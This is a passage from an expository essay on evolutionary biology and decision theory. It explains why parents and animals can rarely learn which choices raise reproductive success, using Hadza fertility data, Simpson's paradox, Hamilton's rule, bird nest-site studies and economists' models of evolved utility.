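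| What the learner counts | Mean | Variance | Lives per option, 10% gain | Lives per option, 1% gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surviving children, Poisson | 2 | 2 | 820 | 79,000 |
| Births to a Hadza girl, counted from her own birth | 3.1 | 11.3 | 1,800 | 181,000 |
| Surviving children of a Hadza woman who has reached 15 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 570 | 57,000 |

The last row applies 57 per cent survival to the 5.5 births of a woman who has reached 15, and assumes that siblings' deaths are unrelated. Under that assumption, a woman would need hundreds of lives to detect a 10 per cent gain. Infections that pass from child to child would raise the variance, and therefore the number of lives needed.

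Blurton-Jones estimated how a Hadza mother's age at a birth affects the child's chance of dying, using records of 205 deaths in 4,341 child-years (a child-year is one child observed for one year). Each additional year of the mother's age went with about 3 per cent lower odds of death in a given year of the child's life, so a mother ten years older had about a quarter lower odds. Although this effect is not small, it only just passed the usual test for statistical significance (p = 0.028), even with that many records. A mother of ten whose children all lived to 20 would have only 200 child-years to learn from.

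Even if an animal didn't require scientific proof and simply tried both options and kept whichever looked better, it would do little better than chance with so few births. Suppose a woman has four children, two under each option, and then adopts the option under which more survived, tossing a coin if there is a tie. If the survival rates are 57 and 62.7 per cent, she picks the better option 54 per cent of the time. If they are 57 and 57.6 per cent, she picks it 50.4 per cent of the time. The economist Arthur Robson has used this shortage of trials to explain why evolution would give animals preferences for things other than offspring.

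### The same results over thousands of generations

Natural selection depends on the same noisy family sizes, and it usually loses a useful new variant. Suppose one person in a stable population of 10,000 carries a new variant that gives a 1 per cent advantage. An ordinary copy of a gene leaves an average of one copy in the next generation, so this one leaves an average of 1.01. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, the chance of leaving none is e to the power of −1.01, or 36 per cent. The chance that the variant has disappeared rises to 53 per cent by the second generation and 62 per cent by the third.

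A few variants survive this early period and become common enough that bad luck in a few families no longer threatens them. Haldane's formula estimates the probability that a single new variant eventually spreads to everyone. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives this probability as about 2s/ρ² for a large population of constant size, where s is the variant's advantage, which has to be small, and ρ² is the variance in the number of offspring. With s at 0.01 and ρ² at 1, the variant spreads to everyone about 2 per cent of the time and otherwise disappears. Doubling the variance would reduce its chance to about 1 per cent, so the random variation in offspring number that makes learning difficult also makes selection less reliable.

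A useful variant's 2 per cent chance of spreading is still 400 times that of a variant with no effect. Ten thousand people carry 20,000 copies of each gene, so a new variant with no effect has one chance in 20,000 of being the copy from which all later ones descend. Mutation can also produce the useful variant again, and on average one in fifty appearances will succeed.

A successful variant takes a long time to spread. If the ratio of the new variant to the old grows by 1 per cent per generation, going from one copy among 20,000 to all but one of them takes about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years at 25 years per generation. However, the variants that succeed tend to have had lucky early generations, so they usually spread faster than this. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* provides equations for the time to spread that include chance as well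 as selection. If having two copies of the variant gives twice the advantage of having one, the equations yield roughly 1,300 generations for this example.

Between 13 and 20 million people live and die while a variant with a 1 per cent advantage spreads. A well-designed experiment could detect that advantage with about 160,000 lives, so selection is not an especially efficient way to tell good designs from bad ones. But selection acts over millions of lives, whereas a lifetime learner has only its own.

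### Choices with large effects

A learner needs far fewer births to detect a large effect. If a choice cut the survival of children from 57 per cent to 28.5, a comparison would take about 43 births per option. If it cut survival to 5.7 per cent, about nine births per option would be enough, although the formula is only approximate for such small samples. A woman who already knew the usual survival rate from her neighbours could manage with fewer still. At a survival rate of 57 per cent, about 3 per cent of families with four children would lose all four by chance, so a woman who did would have some reason to suspect that something was wrong.

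Some choices do have effects this large. Infanticide, which Gurven and Kaplan report at fairly high rates among the Ache, mostly of girls, is one example. Leaving a baby unfed or abstaining from sex for life is just as decisive. But few parents would need to try these things to learn their effects.

Most choices people face are between options that have both kept families going for generations. Selection helps explain why the remaining differences are often small. By the same arithmetic as before, a variant with a 50 per cent advantage would spread from one copy to nearly the whole population in about 50 generations, so an inherited tendency to make a disastrous choice in a familiar situation is unlikely to stay common for long. Choices such as which wholesome food to eat, how far to walk for water and how to share meat among children may each change reproductive success by a few per cent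 or less, which is too little for a parent to notice.

New situations are different, because selection has had no time to remove the bad options. In Gurven and Kaplan's figures for the !Kung of southern Africa, 59 per cent of children in the earlier records reached 15. This rose to 76 per cent among those recorded between 1963 and 1974, when many !Kung had settled near cattle posts and had more milk and government rations. Gurven and Kaplan caution that gaps in the later data may exaggerate the improvement. Even if the figures are right, detecting the difference would take about 115 births, or all the births of 27 women, under each way of life. A community that pooled its experience could plausibly notice the difference, but one mother could not learn it from her own children.

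Infertility is probably the best case for learning from reproductive outcomes within one life. A couple with an infertile partner has no children, whereas most couples have their first within a few years, so a long wait is informative even without a comparison. People can also act on it while they are still young enough to benefit, much as some birds leave a nest site after a single failure. Blurton-Jones writes that changing spouses can make a marked difference to how many children a Hadza man or woman has. He presumes that the hope of a better partner is one motive for divorce, which is common among the Hadza. The women in his records had children with between one and eight men. A childless woman who leaves her husband still doesn't know which of them was infertile, and may find out only if one of them has a child with someone else.

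## Separating one's own choices from other causes

A woman who leaves a childless marriage and has a baby with her next husband has some reason to think that her first husband was infertile. But other things probably changed too. She may have moved to another camp or eaten better that year, and either could explain the baby. This is confounding (step 4 of the argument). Delay and small numbers slow learning, but confounding can make a learner increasingly confident of something false.

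To say that a choice had an effect is to compare what happened with what would have happened after a different choice. Nobody can observe the second outcome, which is called the counterfactual. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In his example, a pupil spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, and the school cannot see what the same pupil would have scored on the standard one. Similarly, a mother sees whether her child lived, but not whether it would have lived if she had fed it differently, or what children she would have had with another man.

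People often deal with the problem by assuming that nothing else has changed. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on concludes that the switch did it. Holland points out that this conclusion depends on the light not already going on and off by itself. The alternative is to compare the average result across many cases with the action and many without it, which works if both sets of cases had the same prospects at the start.

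### A mother in good and lean years

Suppose a forager decides, for each baby, whether to take it on her trips for food or leave it in camp with a relative. Good and lean years are equally common. In good years the trips are short, and she takes the baby 80 per cent of the time. In lean years they are long, and she takes it 20 per cent of the time. The survival rates below are invented.

| | Survival in good years | Survival in lean years | Survival she sees overall | Survival if she always did this |
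| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the baby along | 75% | 35% | 67% | 55% |
| Leaves the baby in camp | 80% | 40% | 48% | 60% |

Babies left in camp survive more often than babies taken along, by 5 percentage points in both good years (80 against 75 per cent) and bad years (40 against 35 per cent). Yet the mother sees 67 per cent of the babies she took along survive (0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 35) and only 48 per cent of those she left (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40). Taking the baby along seems better by 19 points because she mostly does it in good years, when babies are more likely to survive anyway.

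In Holland's formula, the observed difference equals the true effect of a choice plus the difference that would have existed without it, provided the choice has the same effect in every case. If the mother had left every baby in camp, 72 per cent of the ones she actually took would have survived, compared with 48 per cent of the others. The babies she took therefore had a 24-point advantage to begin with, and the trips lowered their survival by 5 points.

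Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It is named after Simpson's 1951 paper, though Karl Pearson and George Yule had pointed it out by 1903, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox*. In an example from the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), aspirin halves the risk of dying within five years, but doctors prescribe it mainly to people with a high risk of heart disease. Patients who take aspirin therefore die 1.5 times as often as those who don't, and a doctor who stopped prescribing it for that reason would be making a bad mistake.

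The mother would make a similar mistake if she learned from her overall results, which favour taking babies along. With her present habits, 57.5 per cent of her babies survive, but only 55 per cent would if she took every baby along. More births wouldn't help, because the overall survival rates would get closer to 67 per cent for babies she takes along and 48 per cent for the others.

To correct the error, she would have to notice what kind of year it was each time and remember it until she knew whether the child had lived. She could then compare good-year babies with each other and lean-year babies with each other. This works only if she has tried both options in the same kind of year. If she has two babies in good years and two in lean years, there is a 46 per cent chance that she treats both good-year babies alike and both lean-year babies alike, which leaves her nothing to compare. Even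 if she could make the right comparisons, she would need about 3,900 births to reliably detect a 5-point difference with her present habits.

She would also have to know that the kind of year was what mattered. Years differ in other ways, such as whether there was an epidemic, whether her husband was at home and where the family camped. Ten such yes-or-no conditions would divide her births into 1,024 groups. Some groupings would also mislead her. If the trips harm babies by making them lose weight, comparing only babies of the same weight would hide some of the harm. So she needs a rough idea of what causes what before her own results can teach her much.

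The example also makes the problem easier by assuming that nothing about the baby affects her decision. *Causal Inference* describes experiments in which researchers assign treatment by tossing a different weighted coin for each group of patients, such as those in critical condition and the rest, so that comparisons within a group are fair. The mother's habit of taking 80 per cent of babies along in good years would work like such a coin if her choice were otherwise random. But if she tends to leave sickly babies behind, the babies in camp will die more often for that reason, even within the same kind of year.

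### How much to help a brother

The hardest thing to learn, on Cosmides and Tooby's account, is how much to help relatives. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours such help. A design that causes its carriers to help a relative can spread when

C < rB,

where C is the reproduction that the helper loses, B is the reproduction that the relative gains, and r is their relatedness, the probability that they share the design because they inherited it from a common ancestor. For full siblings r is ½, for half-siblings ¼ and for first cousins ⅛. Suppose that a woman gives her brother food and expects to raise 0.2 fewer children as a result. If he can expect to raise 0.5 more, selection favours the gift, because half of 0.5 is 0.25. If he can expect only 0.3 more, selection disfavours it.

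To check her decision against the results, the woman would need to know the size of her own family and of her brother's, each with and without the gift. She sees only one of the two sizes for each family. Even if she could see all four, she couldn't work out from them that a brother's child should count half as much as her own, because the half comes from the chance that he carries the same design, which she can't observe. Cosmides and Tooby conclude in their 1994 chapter that she can see nothing that would show whether she helped too much or too little in terms of fitness.

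The missing half is a different problem from confounding, because she lacks a standard for judging the results. Natural selection could provide one, for instance by making a brother's welfare matter to her in itself, though less than her own. She could then learn something about C and B from experience, since she can fairly easily see that food does more for a hungry brother than for a full one. Without such a standard, more results would not help. If she counted only her own grandchildren, she could at best learn to refuse to help her brother whenever she would lose more than she was likely to get back from him.

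She cannot just ask her family either. According to Cosmides and Tooby, natural selection should lead each relative to weigh the same gift differently, for example a gift that would give her brother one more child.

| Person | How that person weighs the gift | Highest cost to the sister that the person favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sister | her loss in full, his gain at half | half a child |
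| Their mother | both equally | one child |
| Her brother | his gain in full, her loss at half | two children |

Their mother weighs the two equally because she is equally related to both. If the gift would cost the sister three-quarters of a child, her mother and brother will both urge her to make it, but selection will favour her refusing. If the brother has a different father, relatedness is only ¼, so the sister's limit falls to a quarter of a child while the mother's stays at one. The Hadza divorce often, so half-siblings were probably common among them.

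Cosmides and Tooby therefore expect children to resist when their parents teach them to be more generous to their siblings than the rule allows. They derive these limits from theory, which doesn't establish how hard real mothers push. Biased advice can still be useful. If even the mother doesn't think a gift is worth making, the sister must lose more by giving it than her sibling would gain, so she can safely refuse. But she can reason this way only if she already knows how her mother's interests differ from her own, and knowing the exact difference amounts to knowing Hamilton's rule. There is less reason to expect bias when parents teach children which mushrooms are poisonous, because both want the children to survive.

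### What other people do

Fitness is also relative, since a design spreads only if its carriers leave more descendants than other people do. Three surviving children is a good result where most women raise two but a poor one where most raise four, so a woman can't judge her success only by how many children she raises. This hardly matters when she is choosing between two options at the same time, because the average family size around her is the same whichever she picks.

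Separating a mother's own choices from other causes matters more when other people's choices affect how well hers turn out. Cosmides and Tooby wrote in 1987 that this happens with some social and reproductive behaviour. For example, a family that moves to an empty valley may thrive until others follow and food runs short. If the mother changes how she feeds her babies at about the time the newcomers arrive, and the next baby dies, she may blame the feeding when the cause was the shortage. To avoid this mistake, she would have to keep track of her neighbours' decisions as well as the weather.

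### Trials, neighbours and causal reasoning

People can learn more about the effects of their choices by experimenting than by passively watching what follows. *Causal Inference* gives the example of someone who wants to know whether looking up at the sky makes passers-by look up too. The experimenter tosses a coin for each pedestrian to decide whether to look up or straight ahead. When the experimenter looks up, 55 per cent of pedestrians do too, compared with 1 per cent when the experimenter looks straight ahead. The coin toss ensures that any other differences between the two groups of pedestrians are due to chance, including differences the experimenter hasn't thought of.

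The mother could toss a coin for each baby, and over a very large number of births she would see the true averages of 55 and 60 per cent without having to recognise good and lean years. On average she would lose no more babies than she does now, because she already takes half of them along. But Holland notes that this method needs a large population. If she has two babies in good years and two in lean years, and chooses at random which two to take along, both good-year babies will get the same treatment one time in three, and the result will be as misleading as before.

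Another method is to try both options on the same individual, one after the other. According to *Causal Inference*, this works if the first trial has no lasting effect, the effect is the same each time, and what would happen without the treatment doesn't change between trials. A mother can more or less meet these conditions when testing whether a food upsets her baby's stomach, because she can give it, stop, and give it again within a week or two. She can't do this with anything that may kill the baby. Her next baby is a different child, born when she is older and perhaps has a toddler to feed. Mates are even harder to compare this way, because any children from the first marriage will remain during the second.

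Comparing neighbours removes some confounding without an experiment. Mothers in a camp share the same weather, so comparing them within a single year removes the difference between good and lean years, even if nobody has noticed that it matters. But neighbours still differ in other ways, as Cosmides and Tooby objected in the case of diet. Mothers who take their babies on trips may be the ones with no relative to leave them with, and having no relative nearby may itself harm a child. Also, if a camp has five births a year, a woman might see 200 in her adult life, far fewer than she needs to detect a 5-point difference, though customs can pool the experience of many more lives.

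When there are few cases, a parent can probably learn the most by reasoning about causes. If a baby chokes on a fruit stone, its mother doesn't need a comparison group to know what happened. If her baby comes back from every long trip hot and listless, she may suspect the trips well before any baby dies. She can do this because she already knows a good deal about heat, thirst and illness, most of it learned from things that happen quickly and often.

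A mother who uses causal reasoning to judge her own choices learns mainly from her baby's distress, an earlier signal than its death. Natural selection probably made that distress unpleasant to her from the start, though she might instead have learned by watching other families that listless babies often die. Causal reasoning is also much weaker when no visible chain of events connects a choice to its result, as with inbreeding.

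## Animals and people who do learn from breeding success

Some animals do change their behaviour according to how their breeding turned out. Many birds nest in the same place again after raising young there and move elsewhere after losing a brood, a pattern biologists call win-stay, lose-switch. If the failure causes the move, step 5 of the argument goes too far in saying that a lifetime learner cannot assign credit from reproductive outcomes.

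A correlation between nest failure and moving is not enough to show this. Weak birds might be more likely both to lose their nests and to die over the winter, and a dead bird fails to return, just like one that has moved.

### Staying and leaving

Haas (1998), in *Effects of Prior Nesting Success on Site Fidelity and Breeding Dispersal*, addressed this problem by making nests fail. She studied American robins and brown thrashers on the North Dakota prairie, where they nest in planted rows of trees that her team could search completely. The team marked 209 robins and 282 thrashers with coloured leg bands. In 1987 Haas randomly chose a third of the banded pairs and removed all eggs or nestlings from every nest they built that season. In 1988 she did the same to half of the thrasher pairs. The table gives the share of birds that returned to breed in the study area the following year.

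| | Raised young | Lost nests naturally | Lost nests to Haas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robins | 44% (72 of 162) | 22% (10 of 46) | 18% (2 of 11) |
| Thrashers | 30% (53 of 177) | 13% (8 of 62) | 12% (8 of 64) |

The birds whose nests Haas emptied returned about as rarely as those that lost their nests naturally. Because she chose the pairs at random, poor health before the experiment is an unlikely explanation. The robin result shows little by itself, with only 11 birds, but a gap as large as the thrashers' would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. (That assumes each bird decided separately, which is doubtful for partners that lost the same nest.)

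Some parents might also have died because they lost a nest, for example from the effort of building another. Haas found no sign of this, since birds that nested more than once in a season returned at about the same rate as birds that nested once. Robins that nested again in the same season moved a median of 71 metres after a natural failure and 42 metres after a success. She concluded that many of the missing birds had moved beyond the study area. Healy (2025), in *Demonstrating the reproductive consequences of cognition*, points out that only records of birds at their new sites can confirm this kind of decision to move.

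A bird can benefit from a single result because it only has to choose whether to stay or move. Suppose that half of all sites are good, with a 70 per cent chance of success each year, and half are poor, with a 30 per cent chance. After one failure, the probability that the site is poor rises from 50 to 70 per cent. The bird then has a 42 per cent chance of success if it stays and a 50 per cent chance if it moves to a random site. After a success, it has a 58 per cent chance if it stays and a 50 per cent chance if it moves. In the long run, birds that stay after a success and move after a failure will spend 70 per cent of their years on good sites and succeed 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for birds that never move.

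These invented figures assume that moving does no harm and that good sites stay good. If sites changed at random every year, last year's result would be useless. Thompson, Uher‐Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Previous reproductive success and environmental variation influence nest‐site fidelity*, a study of emperor geese in Alaska, note that returning to a successful site may be beneficial when habitat differs from place to place in ways that are predictable over time. Moving also doesn't always help. In *Breeding Dispersal by Birds in a Dynamic Urban Ecosystem*, birds of several species moved farther after a failure but did not consistently do better in their new territory. Healy reports that female lance-tailed manakins also tend to leave after a failure but don't necessarily succeed at the next nest.

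It is also unclear how much a bird learns when it leaves. It may simply inherit a rule to move after a failed breeding attempt, as a gull chick inherits its pecking.

An experiment with zebra finches in Healy's review is better evidence of learning. Researchers let the finches choose between green and brown nest material, then gave some of them the colour they liked less. Finches that raised live young in a nest of that colour later preferred it. Natural selection is unlikely to have fixed that preference in advance, so the birds must have learned it from the outcome. But the colour probably had no effect on whether the eggs hatched, so the birds may well have learned a false link between colour and breeding success.

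Healy suggests that birds could learn more accurately if what they changed depended on how breeding failed. A bird might move after a predator takes its eggs, use different nest material after eggs fail to hatch, or reconsider its mate after chicks starve. This would remove some of the confounding, because an empty nest and a starved chick point to different causes. However, Healy says that in many of the studies it is unclear exactly what the birds have learned.

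### Other birds' nests

A bird can see many more results by looking at its neighbours' nests. In the example above, a bird that judges a site by its own single result is right 70 per cent of the time. If it could see ten nests in places of the same quality, and judged by whether most of them succeeded, it would be right about 90 per cent of the time.

Birds do inspect other nests in large numbers. *Nosy neighbours* altered the sizes of pied flycatcher broods in 87 nest boxes and recorded every visit from the third day after hatching. It detected 9,194 visits by 302 adults, about 30 each. Boxes with more chicks attracted more visitors, whether the experiment had added or removed chicks to reach that number.

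Blandine Doligez, Etienne Danchin and Jean Clobert tested in 2002 whether birds act on the breeding success they see. They moved collared flycatcher chicks between plots on the Swedish island of Gotland, so that some plots had large broods and others small ones. According to Wong's *Birds Assess Locals' Success before Moving into the Neighborhood*, birds looking for somewhere to breed preferred the plots with many chicks. The parents already living there tended to leave, because they had too many chicks to feed and the chicks grew scrawny.

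The newcomers were therefore moving into places that the residents were abandoning. They seem to have responded to the number of chicks, which the researchers had increased without improving the plot. A large brood may contain underweight chicks that will not live to breed. *Blue Tits Use Fledgling Quantity And Quality As Public Information* describes an experiment that separated the number of fledglings from their condition by moving nestlings so that patches with more fledglings had fledglings in worse condition. It concludes that blue tits use both signals.

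Some birds also learn from the success of other species. Indiana Public Media's *Copy your neighbors, but only when they're successful* (2024) describes a 2013 study in which pied flycatchers copied the nest-box choices of great tits if the tits appeared to be doing well.

Other studies have found weaker effects. Jomaa, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Western Bluebirds (Sialia mexicana) Use Public Information for Prospecting*, put up 200 nest boxes in ten Californian vineyards and made five look as if bluebirds had bred there successfully. This affected which boxes bluebirds inspected but not where they nested. Studies of tree swallows disagree. *Assessment of individual and conspecific reproductive success as determinants of breeding dispersal* reports that females were more likely to leave after their own failures, but found no evidence that their neighbours' breeding success mattered.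 *Nonideal nest box selection by tree swallows breeding in farmlands* reports that swallows did use their neighbours' breeding success, and that doing so could lead them to farms where fewer of their own chicks fledged.

### Why a cuckoo's host should not learn from its first brood

The common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and the cuckoo hatchling pushes out the host's eggs and chicks. Many hosts throw out cuckoo eggs that look only slightly different from their own, yet feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their young.

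In 1993 the biologist Arnon Lotem proposed an explanation for why cuckoo hosts do not learn to recognize their own chicks. If a host learned what its chicks look like from its first brood, and a cuckoo took over that nest, the host would see only the cuckoo and would then reject its own chicks in every later brood.

A simplified version of the calculation shows why such learning does not pay. Let p be the chance that a cuckoo takes over any one nest, b the value to the host of raising a brood of its own, and s what the host saves by abandoning a cuckoo chick early. A host that learns from its first brood and a host that accepts every chick do equally well in the first year. In any later brood, their results differ in only two cases:

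- There was a cuckoo in the first nest but there isn't one now. The learner rejects its own young and loses b.
- There was no cuckoo in the first nest but there is one now. The learner rejects the cuckoo and saves s.

Each case has a probability of p(1 − p), so learning is beneficial only if s is larger than b, however common cuckoos are. This is rarely true, because the cuckoo has already destroyed the host's brood, so the host can save only the effort of feeding the cuckoo and, with luck, enough time to nest again.

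Learning to recognise eggs is safer, because a host's own eggs usually lie in the nest beside the cuckoo's. A host that mistook the cuckoo's egg for its own in its first year would later accept both kinds, and so would do no worse than a bird that never learned. Moskát, Bán and Hauber (2014), in *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs*, found some support for egg learning among great reed warblers at a Hungarian site where cuckoos use about 64 per cent of nests. They put a foreign egg into each nest before the warbler began to lay, and another once the clutch had reached five. Seven of eight first-time breeders accepted both eggs. Eleven older birds rejected foreign eggs more often, and four of these accepted the first egg but rejected the second. The researchers acknowledge that the older birds may have rejected more because they had seen more cuckoos. If the warblers do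 learn, they learn from how their eggs look, regardless of what happens to the eggs afterwards.

*Ejecting chick cheats* (Grim, 2011) disputes Lotem's assumption that hosts must learn to recognise their young. In many host species, first-time breeders already reject foreign eggs, and in most species studied, older females are no better at it. Some hosts also reject chicks. Gerygones, which are small Australian birds, pick up living bronze-cuckoo chicks in their beaks and throw them out of the nest, sometimes before the cuckoo can destroy the brood, although the two studies that recorded this were small.

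*Nestling discrimination without recognition* (Grim, Kleven and Mikulica, 2003) proposed that a host may not need to recognise a cuckoo chick to reject it. A parent that stopped feeding any chick that took much longer to grow up than its own young would abandon cuckoos without learning anything about them. These cases count against Lotem's explanation of why hosts accept cuckoo chicks, but they do not make it any safer for a host to learn from its first brood.

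Coots seem to run a smaller risk. Females sometimes lay eggs in other coots' nests, and parents learn anew each year to tell their own chicks from the others. This should limit the damage from a mistake to one season, though *How to learn to recognize conspecific brood parasitic offspring* reports that differences in fitness do not fully explain the yearly relearning.

### Learning to look after young

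Parents may also get better at raising young with experience. Healy notes that inexperienced birds typically do less well than mature ones, but that researchers have almost never separated the effects of experience and age. Pairs that stay together often coordinate their work better at the second attempt, which could also be learning.

The same difficulty affects the primate evidence. In many monkeys and apes, first-born infants die more often than later ones. A first-time mother has less practice, but she is usually also younger, smaller and lower in rank. First-born human babies often also face higher risks, partly because a first labour tends to be longer and harder.

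Even if practice is the cause, the first child's survival is probably not what teaches the parent. A woman who nurses a baby eight times a day for a year does so nearly 3,000 times, and each time she finds out within minutes whether the baby has fed and settled. Parental skills can also improve in animals without offspring of their own, as in the birds Healy describes as helpers, which feed other birds' chicks. Brown jay helpers forage more effectively as they get older.

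A mother can become much better at feeding babies during her first child's first year, whatever happens to the child later. The child's eventual survival could still teach her something, such as how soon to wean, but it would give her only one result to learn from.

### Customs that no one person worked out

A community of 500 people with 20 births a year would take about 115 years to produce the roughly 2,300 births needed to detect a 10 per cent improvement in child survival. Customs could still improve without anyone keeping count if people copied families that were doing well, or if communities with better customs grew faster.

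The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued that many customs arose this way, and uses the preparation of bitter manioc as an example. The root contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, separate the fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitterness and prevents immediate sickness, but it can leave enough poison to damage health over years. A woman who skipped the other steps would save much work and notice nothing wrong, so Henrich thinks her own experience would teach her to skip them.

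Pregnant and breastfeeding women on Yasawa Island in Fiji follow taboos against eating certain sea creatures. Joseph and Natalie Henrich reported in 2010 that the taboos covered the most toxic species and reduced a woman's chance of fish poisoning by 30 per cent during pregnancy and 60 per cent while breastfeeding. Women learned the taboos from their families and from respected people in the community.

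The Fijian case is weaker evidence of learning from births than it first appears. Fish poisoning usually makes people ill within a day, and it affects men and children too. Islanders could have learned from ordinary meals which fish were dangerous, and then decided that pregnant women should take extra care. The Henrichs estimated how many poisonings the taboos prevented, not how many more children survived. They also found taboos with no apparent benefit, as one would expect if people copy customs without being able to check whether they work.

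People may also understand manioc better than Henrich's account suggests. Its bitterness is a warning, and the harm can be sudden. In parts of Africa, outbreaks of konzo, a paralysis of the legs, have followed when drought or war led people to shorten the processing. A community could notice and remember such outbreaks. Researchers also tend to choose useful customs as examples, so it is hard to tell how reliably cultural evolution removes harmful ones.

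If Henrich is even partly right, customs add to step 6. Women could copy a safe way to process manioc, so selection did not have to give them an inborn dislike of half-processed manioc. Selection still had to give people a tendency to copy, and probably some sense of whom to copy.

### A narrower claim

The cases differ in what the learner observes, how soon it does so, and how much it has to work out.

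| What changes | What the learner observes | How soon | How often | What the learner may not have to work out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nest site, after own failure | Eggs or chicks gone | Days to weeks | Once or a few times a year | That the site is the thing to change |
| Nest site, from neighbours | Number and condition of chicks | The same season | Up to dozens of visits | That chicks are a sign of a good site |
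| Nest material | Live young, or none | Weeks | Once per nest | Perhaps that material matters |
| Care of young | Whether the young feed and settle | Minutes | Thousands of times | That a distressed infant needs something |
| Diet in pregnancy, by custom | Who falls ill after eating | Hours to a day | Over many people's meals | Which foods to avoid, after copying others |

Animals can learn from some reproductive outcomes, such as losing a clutch. Of these observations, that one comes closest to fitness, but none of them is fitness itself. A bird that sees its chicks fledge still doesn't know whether they will survive the winter, and the flycatchers on Gotland chose plots where the chicks were thin.

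Step 5 therefore needs qualifying. An animal or person can learn from a reproductive outcome within one lifetime if the outcome arrives within a season, the choice has a large effect, and inheritance or copying has already narrowed down what to change. Otherwise, the learner cannot tell from its surviving offspring or grandchildren which of its many ordinary choices helped. Step 6 has to allow for a tendency to copy as well as for rewards and inherited responses.

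The narrower claim rules out more for some animals than for others. A thrasher that loses a nest in May can build another the same summer, whereas a woman whose child dies at three has usually spent four years on that pregnancy and child.

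## Models of why selection rewards more than offspring

Step 6 of the argument, the claim that selection must install proximal rewards, depends on two gaps in a person's knowledge. Her own life doesn't teach her how diet affects her descendants, and she doesn't inherit that knowledge either. If she were born knowing which foods were good for her, she could eat well without learning it from her grandchildren. A few economists have built models that help to distinguish these gaps. These economists use utility, a number that represents how much an individual wants something, to ask why people want food, sex and warmth for their own sake, and not just as means to having children, if selection acts only on descendants.

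Utility is a broader idea than reward, because an individual can also act on a utility by looking ahead. For example, someone who wants grandchildren can save money for them without having learned to do so from having grandchildren.

### Learning from meals and learning from births

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, starts with a two-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. The options might be two valleys that none of the learner's ancestors visited. Each day in a valley yields some amount of food, and each amount of food adds, on average, a certain number of offspring. This relation between food and offspring is old, so selection has had time to act on it, even though the valleys are new. A learner born valuing food according to that relation, with many days to try both valleys, will find, by a simple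 rule of thumb, the valley that produces more offspring.

The learner's utility function for food has to match the way food affects the number of offspring. Suppose that offspring increase with the square root of food. One valley gives four units every day, and the other gives nine units or nothing, with equal chances. The variable valley yields more food on average, 4.5 units against 4, but the steady valley is better for offspring, because the square root of 4 is 2 and half the square root of 9 is 1.5. A learner that valued each unit of food equally would settle in the variable valley. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, also proves a converse. Any rule that does as well as possible whatever the payoffs turn out to be must choose as if it used this utility function.

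Animals can be good at such problems when the payoff is food. In 1978 the biologists John Krebs, Alex Kacelnik and Peter Taylor let great tits choose between two options with unknown chances of success. Robson reports that the birds gave up some food in the short run to find out which option was better, and came within 5 per cent of the theoretical maximum payoff.

A learner that judged its options by births would have only a few results to go on. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example in which option A leads to two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has these probabilities reversed. An individual tries each option once and commits to whichever produced more, tossing a coin after a tie. A produces more with probability 4/9, and the options tie with probability 4/9, so the individual commits to A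 two-thirds of the time and to B, the worse option, one-third of the time.

Those who experiment in this way average 1.56 offspring from the option they commit to. Individuals born preferring A average 1.67, so their numbers double relative to the experimenters' in about ten generations. If the experimenters tried each option three times before committing, 21 per cent would still choose B, even though A produces a quarter more offspring.

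An inborn liking for A is useful only if A was also the better option for earlier generations. Robson and Robalino allow for this with a model of an animal that divides its time among several foods, each available in several places. If the chance of finding each food in each place had stayed the same for long enough, selection could fix where the animal goes and how long it spends on each food. More plausibly, these chances change too quickly for that. The best result selection can then produce is an inborn utility for combinations of foods, with the individual, who knows the area, choosing the places.

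These models compare a learner that values food with one that values only births. They don't rule out an animal that understands how food leads to births and so doesn't need to learn the connection by counting either.

### Liking as a correction for mistaken beliefs

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, consider an animal that makes only one decision in its life, so it cannot learn from results. How well it chooses depends on how well its beliefs fit the world. The animal can accept an option, such as a chance to eat, or reject it. If it accepts, it succeeds with probability p, where success might mean living long enough to breed. If it rejects, it succeeds with probability q. The true gain from accepting is Δ = p − q.

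The animal doesn't see p or q. It has a rough impression of each, and subtracts one from the other to get a perceived gain, δ. Success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. The act of accepting can have a utility of its own, y, so the animal accepts when

y + δ > 0.

When y is zero, the animal wants only to succeed, so it eats only when it believes eating will help. When y is above zero, it also likes eating. The table shows the effect of setting y to 0.04 in three cases.

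| Perceived gain (δ) | True gain (Δ) | Choice with y = 0 | Choice with y = 0.04 | Effect of the liking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.02 | +0.05 | Reject | Accept | Gains 0.05 |
| −0.06 | −0.05 | Reject | Reject | None |
| −0.03 | −0.01 | Reject | Accept | Loses 0.01 |

In the top row, the animal wrongly thinks that eating will do it slight harm, and the liking overrides the mistake. In the middle row, it thinks eating is harmful enough that the liking makes no difference. In the bottom row, it is right that it shouldn't eat, and the liking causes an error. If the three cases were equally common, the liking would still raise the chance of success by an average of 1.3 percentage points.

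A slightly stronger liking changes the animal's choice only when the animal was already close to indifferent. Selection therefore favours a higher y as long as accepting in those borderline cases is beneficial on average. The best value is the one at which the true gain in borderline cases averages zero, or in symbols

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0.

Suppose the average true gain is 0.02 + 0.5δ. An animal that sees no difference between eating and not eating (δ = 0) would then gain 0.02 on average by eating. The average true gain is zero at δ = −0.04, so the best y is 0.04, as in the table. Accepting at δ = −0.03 gains 0.005 on average, so the animal in the bottom row made the right choice even though it turned out badly.

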